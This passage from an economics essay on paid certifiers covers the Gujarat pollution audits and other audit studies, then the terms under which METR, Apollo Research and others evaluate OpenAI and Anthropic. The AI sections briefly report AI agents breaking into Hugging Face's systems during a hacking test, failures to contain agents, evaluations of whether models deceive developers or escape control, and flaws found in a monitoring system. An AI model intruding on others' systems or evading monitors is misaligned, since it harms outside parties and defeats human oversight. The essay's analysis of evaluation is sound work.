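Lizzeri finds instead that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. This result holds because his model assumes that certifiers are honest and measure quality exactly. A producer then gains nothing by shopping around for a certifier, since each would give it the same result. Buyers also know which certifier reveals more.

Competition among certifiers is more likely to improve reports when products are simple enough for certifiers to agree and buyers can see every report a producer has bought. It is more likely to inflate reports when certifiers' results vary and producers can hide the bad ones. Even then, good producers would prefer a strict certifier, but they gain from choosing one only if buyers can recognise it as strict.

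Even where these conditions hold, competition can undermine the honesty that Lizzeri assumes. If competition pushes fees down to the cost of an examination, certifiers have no future profit to lose by cheating. In the reputation condition, π is then zero, and any certifier with a discount factor below 1 would take a bribe. Certifiers would need another reason to stay honest, such as a fine of at least 100 for each false pass.

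## What happens in practice when producers pay their own auditors?

To find out whether an auditor told the truth, someone with no reason to lie has to measure the same thing again, which rarely happens. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers sent a second team to measure pollution at factories soon after the auditors' visits. They also changed how a randomly chosen half of the factories hired and paid their auditors, and later checked whether those factories polluted less. The experiment therefore tests both whether auditors report falsely when producers hire and pay them and whether producers work harder when auditors report truthfully.

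### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat ordered the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator, because the regulator's own inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled waste water and chimney gas, and sent their results to the plant and the regulator. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

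The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors must have skipped some measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use. Industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed them up.

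The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 plants of this type in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. They left 240 plants under the usual system and moved the other 233 to a reformed one for the audits of 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
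2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. These back-checks came without warning, although auditors knew the odds.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

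Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did back-checks, repeating measurements at a sample of plants under the usual system, where auditors did not expect it. For soot and dust in chimney gas, auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the limit, but the back-checks found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors also missed some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

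The table, calculated from their estimates, covers all the pollutants they compared.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Just below the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Just below the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of all readings as within the limit. The reform cut this to 5 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the reform still reported twice as many readings just below the limit as the back-checks found.

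If auditors never failed a compliant plant, these error rates mean that they passed about 65 percent of excessive readings under the usual system and 14 percent under the reform. In Example A, a test that passes every good product and 65 percent of bad ones leaves the producer's effort at zero, because buyers learn too little from a pass. With a false-pass rate of 14 percent, effort is about 0.34. In Gujarat, the regulator takes the place of the buyers, and it had responded to unreliable reports much as buyers would, by reviewing the audits only cursorily.

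Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 of them in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reform, in which plants did not hire their own auditors. The reform therefore led firms that were willing to falsify reports for their clients to report more truthfully, rather than simply attracting more honest auditors.

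### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at as many of the plants as they could, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

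Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 percent. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to spend money cleaning up.

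Part of the average effect comes from a few plants under the usual system with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings are genuine, because those plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also very dirty. They estimate that the reform cost about 1,300 dollars per plant and produced benefits worth 7,300 dollars, but they call these figures far from definitive.

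### Which parts of the reform mattered

The experiment can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If a central fund paid the fee but plants still chose their auditors, a plant could look for a lenient one. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, since it would bring in clients. An auditor paid a higher fee but never checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

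The higher fee may have mattered less than it seems. The reform paid auditors 21,000 rupees more than plants usually did, but travelling to the plants and analysing the samples added about 26,000 to an auditor's costs. The reputation condition depends on future profit, and the average auditor who began doing the work properly earned no extra profit.

The evidence for the bonus is better. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when pay began to depend on accuracy. It did not jump at the other plants. This comparison is less reliable than the main experiment, since something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence for back-checks. Auditors under the usual system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise back-check.

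Back-checking 20 percent of visits deters habitual lying more than it deters a single lie. An auditor who falsifies one visit has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a check on it. If the checks are independent, the chance that none of ten falsified visits is checked is only 11 percent. However, the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

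### Vehicle tests where the price is fixed

Car owners in New York State also choose who tests their cars. The state licenses private garages, petrol stations and dealers to check vehicle emissions, and fixes the price of a test at about 27 dollars in the New York City area and 11 elsewhere. A station can't attract customers by charging less, but it can offer a better chance of passing. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 to see whether competition made stations more lenient.

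Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so each extra rival meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed now passed. The first rival had about three times the average effect. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year, so stations had reason to worry about losing them.

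Nobody retested the same cars, so the fraud is an inference from patterns in the data. Stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of city governments and electric utilities, had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when more stations were nearby. This is evidence against the other possible explanation, that cars near a cluster of garages were in better condition.

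The different test rules for older and newer cars provide further evidence. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven some distance. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators not ready and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes was an easier way to get an older car through. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones, whereas better repairs or friendlier service should have helped both groups.

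New stations responded more strongly to competition than established ones. With no rivals nearby, they passed slightly fewer cars than established stations did, but each rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established stations. Two in five new stations closed within a year, so many had little future income to protect and needed customers urgently.

The fixed price rules out one explanation from the theory, that competition makes certifiers dishonest by driving down their fees. Stations were competing for service and repair business, which was worth much more than the fee. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs over 2,200 dollars a year, with a typical gross margin of about half. A lenient test could therefore help a station keep a customer worth about 1,100 dollars a year before overheads.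 As with the consulting contracts that Enron allegedly gave Andersen, the producer's most valuable payment was for work other than certification.

Government oversight did not remove the problem. In 2010, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks on test stations, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But an inspector who openly visits a station can't tell whether the cars it passed last month deserved to pass. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers repeated the auditor's measurements soon after they were taken.

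### Factory audits with different payers

Neither study isolates the effect of who pays. In New York, the car's owner or operator pays for every test, and the Gujarat reform changed who paid at the same time as it made its other changes. Audits of working conditions in supplier factories come closer to doing so. Many international companies require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct and use private auditors to check that they do. In 2012, a factory in Pakistan passed such an audit weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

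Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by the same auditing company. The average audit listed 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the supplier or an agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did.

The researchers compared audits of the same supplier at different times, so lasting differences between good and bad factories can't explain the gap. The buyer nearly always decided who would pay and, according to the researchers' interviews, did not base that decision on the supplier's record of violations. The result also held when the researchers excluded audits under outside certification schemes, where the factory might have chosen the auditor.

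An effect of 8 percent is similar in size to the effects of the audit team's make-up. Teams with both men and women reported 7 percent more violations than all-male teams, and teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer. Better-trained teams found more violations. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Auditor Working Conditions Limit Supply Chain Transparency* adds that auditors work more honestly and thoroughly when their own working conditions improve.

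The 8 percent is a difference between two sets of reports. Nobody returned to these factories to count the actual violations, and auditors paid by the buyer may also have missed many of them.

The records offer some evidence that factories improved. Auditors found about 0.9 fewer violations on a second audit than on the first, and 2.8 fewer by the fourth. Factories may have fixed the problems or learned to hide them. Surprise audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance, so last-minute concealment probably doesn't explain the whole decline. In *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (2020), a later study of thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill concluded that improvement depends on the institutions around a factory and on the design of the monitoring programme.

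### Bond ratings

Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. This is stronger evidence that payment affects ratings than a difference alone would be, because two agencies may disagree for many reasons unrelated to who pays them.

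In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency. Both assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of loans or bonds. The surveillance team's assessments were more accurate than the business team's ratings, and the difference between them helped predict which ratings the agency would later lower. Both teams worked for the same agency, so the source of its income can't by itself explain why one was more accurate, but the business team had more reason to please clients.

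Competition seems to have made ratings worse. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market for corporate bond ratings. This fits the theory of certifier shopping, although the rival's growth was not randomized. All three studies examine the accuracy of ratings, so they don't show whether stricter ratings would have led issuers to make safer bonds.

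### Certificates that producers don't buy

Cases where producers can't choose the certifier help show how they respond to certificates. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade from the county's own inspectors. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) reported that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. For years this was a leading example of disclosure improving quality.

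Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) challenged the result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit southern California before the grades began. With better data, they found a similar fall in illness in other southern counties, which had not changed their grading. The rise in inspection scores isn't conclusive either, because inspectors may have become more generous once a low grade could drive customers away.

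eBay doesn't sell its seller badges either. In 2009, it replaced its Powerseller badge with the stricter Top Rated Seller badge, which it changed again in 2016 to rely more on what sellers did. Under the 2009 rules, sellers also had to keep low star ratings and disputes below about 0.5 percent of their transactions. In return, eBay gave them a 20 percent discount on its commission and a better position in search results. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Certification, Reputation and Entry*, compared 400 product markets in which different shares of sellers lost their badges.

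The only existing sellers who clearly changed their behaviour were those who lost the badge, improved their service and won it back within three months. So some sellers near a standard will work to reach it, as the high-cost producer does in Example B. But this group by definition includes only sellers who succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many others tried and failed, or never tried.

The stricter badge also changed who entered the market. About 3 percent more new sellers entered markets where the share of sellers with a badge fell by 10 percent more, although this effect faded after six months. The newcomers included more very good and very bad sellers. A rarer badge was worth more to the best sellers, while the worst were harder to spot because many reasonably good sellers had just lost their badges.

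More honest feedback after eBay's 2008 reform changed how sellers behaved, but much of the gain in quality came from buyers moving to sellers who were already better. Hui and colleagues report that, in eBay's internal data, poor sellers stayed on the site but sold far less, and that their shrinking sales accounted for 49 to 77 percent of the improvement. This qualifies the earlier evidence that the reform worked mainly by making existing sellers behave better.

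### Payment, selection and checking

The factory audits provide the closest estimate of what payment does by itself. The same company did the auditing whoever paid, and suppliers that paid had usually not made that decision themselves. Payment by the supplier reduced reported violations by 8 percent. This reduction matters if a missed violation is a locked fire exit, but it is small compared with the falsification in Gujarat, where plants both chose and paid their auditors. The comparison is only rough because the two figures measure different things.

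The New York tests suggest why the choice of auditor could matter more than who pays the fee. The state fixed the fee, so stations could not compete on price, yet they became more lenient as customers gained alternatives. Even if the state had paid the fee, stations would still have wanted the owners' repair business. A reform that only sends the fee through a central fund has the same weakness, because the producer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again or giving it other work.

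Preventing producers from choosing their auditors doesn't ensure accurate reports. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and an assigned client can save money by skipping the measurements, and only a check on the work will reveal this. Reported pollution jumped when Gujarat introduced a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that some auditors had still been under-reporting despite assignment, a flat fee and back-checks. None of these studies changed only who selects the auditor, or only who checks the work, so they can't show which matters more.

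## Who audits frontier AI developers, on what terms, and for whose money?

Factory owners in Gujarat both chose and paid their auditors. Frontier AI developers also choose who examines them, but METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that examines several of them, takes no fee for this work. A developer therefore can't pay METR for a favorable report, though it can still decide whether METR can examine its unreleased models.

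The clearest examples in late 2026 come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The outsiders who examine these companies mostly call themselves evaluators or assessors. They usually publish findings about particular risks instead of awarding a pass or a fail, but they are still certifiers in the sense used in the economic models.

Until recently, the developer could often stop an evaluator's report from being published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with evaluators, who needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. The contracts treated their own terms and the evaluators' results on unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators did publish their work, but the extracts set no limit on OpenAI's reasons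 for refusing approval.

In the models, certifiers set their disclosure rules in advance, but under these contracts the producer decided what to release after seeing the result. Readers might therefore see only the favourable reports, as with certifier shopping.

### A proposed scale of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. It defines a frontier system as a general-purpose one no more than a year behind the best, and a frontier audit as one that checks a developer's claims about safety and security and compares its systems and practices with relevant standards. The auditor needs secure access to non-public information.

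The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the developer only uses it internally. Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since developers alter their systems constantly.

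Not every audit justifies the same confidence, so they describe four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides. This is the peak of current practice. | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
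| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how much the auditor has to take on trust, not how safe the developer is. A careless developer audited at AAL-2 could receive a worse report than a careful one audited at AAL-1. In the terms of Example A, a higher level means a more accurate test. Because the developer can hide less, there are fewer false passes in particular, which are the more damaging kind of error.

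Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people to wait before moving between audit firms and developers. They propose standard terms of engagement to prevent certifier shopping, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The 48 authors include staff of METR and of two other organizations that now assess OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce. These authors know the work from the inside, but their employers also stand to gain if audits become common. (Not every author endorses every claim.)

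### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access close to that of its own staff. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as intended).

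METR's access is the highest of three tiers that NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
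| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and it keeps customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture off limits. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This is a large change from the terms in OpenAI's 2025 extracts, because readers will at least learn that METR objects.

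The terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. The same fact may be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, details of how a company trains a model could help a rival copy the model and also help an evaluator explain why it misbehaves.

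SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, still works under the older kind of terms. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore stands to gain from Anthropic's good opinion while judging Anthropic's work.

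Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's internal documents. He was commenting as an outsider, and other security specialists in the same article welcomed the arrangement.

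The comparison with bank examiners also fails because a bank can't choose its examiner, who works for the regulator. Anthropic chose METR, and experts told Reuters that this power to choose raises doubts about the evaluators' independence at both companies.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organizations, each with a different task.

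Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

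METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two also plan to test the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its models. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

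The fourth organization, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to explain what it does. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. A consultant who finds a fault for a client may well make the product safer, but through the advice itself rather than the prospect of a published report.

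OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo's assessors, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

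Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo, for example, that the company skipped a safety test, Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

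Readers may take a refusal as a bad sign, like a missing certificate in Example A, but the inference is weaker here because OpenAI may have refused to protect a real trade secret. An employee may also hesitate to tell Apollo anything that OpenAI will later be asked to confirm.

Critics said these terms fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by NPR, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees at all. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, argued that embedded auditing fails if the company hires the auditors for a specific job.

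Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of assessors' teams. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

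A narrow assessment may still be good. Apollo's four claims concern serious dangers, and six people could learn more by testing four claims closely than by surveying the whole company. But a developer with a say over the claims can steer assessors towards its strengths. It may also neglect whatever they don't examine, as the smoke alarm maker neglected its batteries to improve its sensors.

### Who pays the evaluators

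Among the evaluators that have published their funding policies in any detail, METR has the strictest. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. METR's *Why donate?* states that it also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

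The policy applied to METR's most prominent investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. METR used the credits for the investigation and did not profit from them, but without them it would have had to raise that money from donors or do less work.

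Donors can now cover large bills. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative. In August 2026, METR reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

Other evaluators can take money from developers. In 2025, OpenAI said that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or free or subsidised use of its models, and that some decline. The compensation never depends on the results. This is a flat fee, as in Example A, so it removes the crudest reward for a favourable report but not the hope of being hired again, which was what mattered to the garages in New York.

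Anthropic has set a stricter test of independence. Its evaluators should not, for example, hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement for tests of its models with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. A large consultancy may have other business with a developer, so a rule that covered only funding for the evaluation would not be enough to show that the consultancy is independent.

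Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. By 2024, it had developed tests for deception under a contract with the British government's AI Safety Institute and tested an OpenAI service before its release. Government contracts give it some income that no developer controls. Goodfire is also a business. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. A firm that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has more at stake than its fee.

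The table sets two of these arrangements beside the usual system in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, usual system | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The plant | METR's donors | OpenAI offers its assessors payment |
| What the auditor examines | Waste water and chimney gas | Risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims |
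| What the producer can keep from readers | Nothing, officially: the regulator receives the results | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information |
| Who has to act on the report | The regulator | Nobody | Nobody |

The last row matters as much as the others. The consequences of a report on an AI developer are much less certain than the price premium in Example A or the regulator's penalties in Gujarat.

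### Access as a form of payment

In the standard models, any competent certifier can test the product. An evaluator of frontier AI, however, depends on the developer for access to models, records and staff, and the developer can usually withdraw it. This access may be worth more than a fee to an organization whose purpose is to study dangerous AI.

The reputation condition shows what difference this makes. Suppose an evaluator charges nothing but values its access at 25 a year, as much as the certifier in Example A could earn in fees. With a discount factor of 0.8, its future access is worth 100 today. It has just found something bad. If it reports the finding, the developer ends its access with probability r. If it hides the finding, the public discovers this with probability d, and the evaluator's reports become worthless, along with its access. Honesty costs it 100r on average and concealment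 costs it 100d, so it reports honestly only if

d ≥ r

In the original condition, a more valuable future always made honesty easier, because only a dishonest certifier could lose it. Here, an honest evaluator may also lose future access. Doubling the value of that access doubles the expected loss from both candour and concealment, so it doesn't change which is the better choice. That depends on whether concealment is more likely to be punished than candour.

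Donations can lower the necessary chance of discovery. Suppose donors provide support worth another 15 a year, or 60 in total today, and would stop only if they learned that the evaluator had hidden a finding. Concealment now costs 160d, so the condition becomes d ≥ 0.625r. If the developer would retaliate half the time, the necessary chance of discovery falls from 50 percent to about 31 percent. But donors who support the evaluator because of its access may leave when the developer shuts it out, which would return the condition to d ≥ r.

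METR has described this pressure in its own work. In early 2026, it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape human control. The companies could not veto the whole public report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR offered the silent exit partly because its work relies on good relationships with the companies. For the same reason, METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions.

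A silent exit creates the same problem as the hidden test results in Asseyer and Weksler's model. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined the exercise and withdrew when it saw its results.

An evaluator may also soften a report for public-spirited reasons, even if the developer makes no threats and the evaluator doesn't fear losing its own access. While writing about the Hugging Face attack, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting anyone to investigate future incidents. METR says this worry influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI had set the dates that the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information, while METR kept the right to describe the terms in outline.

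There is also evidence so far that evaluators can criticise developers without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. In October, METR published vulnerabilities that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the next month. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR complained that its data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more.

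In these cases r appears to have been low, but they come from a period of intense public attention, when shutting out a well-known critic would have been embarrassing. They also can't show how many claims evaluators dropped before publication. The best evidence on that is METR's own admissions, which suggest that access affects a report's tone and detail more than its main conclusions.

Even if a fund paid evaluators on behalf of the whole industry, they would still depend on each developer for access, which the developer could refuse.

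### What the law requires

The main commitment covering several developers is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of independent assessment. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. A developer can apparently keep to the accord while choosing its own assessors and negotiating different terms with each.

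Courts may still act after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a lawsuit can make safety failures expensive, and an outside report might serve as evidence, but the lawsuit doesn't give any evaluator a right to enter the company.

Legislation could create such a right, but it is hard to tell where state legislation stands. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to designate private bodies to certify AI developers, an arrangement now often called independent verification. An essay from July 2026 says the bill failed, but later reports say the governor signed it in September. Both could be correct if legislators revived the bill late in the session. Other measures that bear on outside audits include California's AB 1405, Illinois's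 SB 315, a pilot programme in Connecticut and the federal FRONTIER Act. Because accounts of SB 813 conflict so much, only the official legislative records can reliably show which of these measures are in force.

The important details are who appoints the auditor and whether the developer can refuse it access. A law that guaranteed access would bring r close to zero while the appointment lasted. But if the developer could still choose a different auditor the following year, much of the pressure would remain.

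## Does an AI safety certificate reward safety when the harm falls on outsiders?

In Example A, the producer's reward for a good report comes entirely from buyers. A family buying an electric heater has a strong reason to pay more for a safe one, because an unsafe one could burn down its own home. A company buying an AI system has much less reason to pay more for a model that won't break into someone else's computers.

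### The comparison with electrical appliances

Supporters of private certification for AI often cite Underwriters Laboratories as a model, since manufacturers pay for its tests and its mark is widely trusted. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, accepts that this arrangement works but doubts that it would work for AI. The people who buy an appliance are usually the people it might injure, so they want safe products, and manufacturers want a rigorous test to show buyers. But much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never agreed to bear it. Weil gives the example of a rogue model that attacks a company without directly harming the model's developer or user.

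OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so no buyer's payment depended on how well the company had contained them. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks that summer.

The laboratory's history complicates the comparison. Weil stresses that the fire insurers behind the original bureau lost money when buildings burned, and he uses this to argue for requiring AI developers to carry insurance. In his account, the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to the insurers. Dranove and Jin report that the bureau also charged for its tests, but those fees may have done little harm because the insurers were in charge and had their own money at stake.

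The insurers also had a reason to care about outsiders, because a company that insured a whole street would have to pay if a faulty heater in one house set fire to the next. The early laboratory is therefore weak evidence that buyers' demand for safety is enough to keep a certifier rigorous. Weil's claim about the laboratory today is plausible, but he gives no figures for how much more buyers pay for a product with the mark. Manufacturers might also want the mark because shops or building inspectors require it.

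### Example A with harm to outsiders

Suppose that "good" in Example A now means safe. A safe product is still worth 100 more than an unsafe one to everyone together, but buyers bear only a share s of the harm that an unsafe one does. The certificate is free, honest and perfectly accurate. Buyers pay a premium of 100s for a safe product, so apart from any price they would pay for an unsafe one, the producer expects to earn

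100s × e − 100e²

and its best choice is e = 0.5s. If buyers bear a fifth of the harm, effort is 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the total surplus is 9 instead of 25. The producer keeps 1 of that surplus, and outsiders get the other 8 without paying for it.

| Share of harm borne by buyers | Price premium | Effort | Surplus | Highest flat fee for the certificate | Discount factor needed for an honest certifier |
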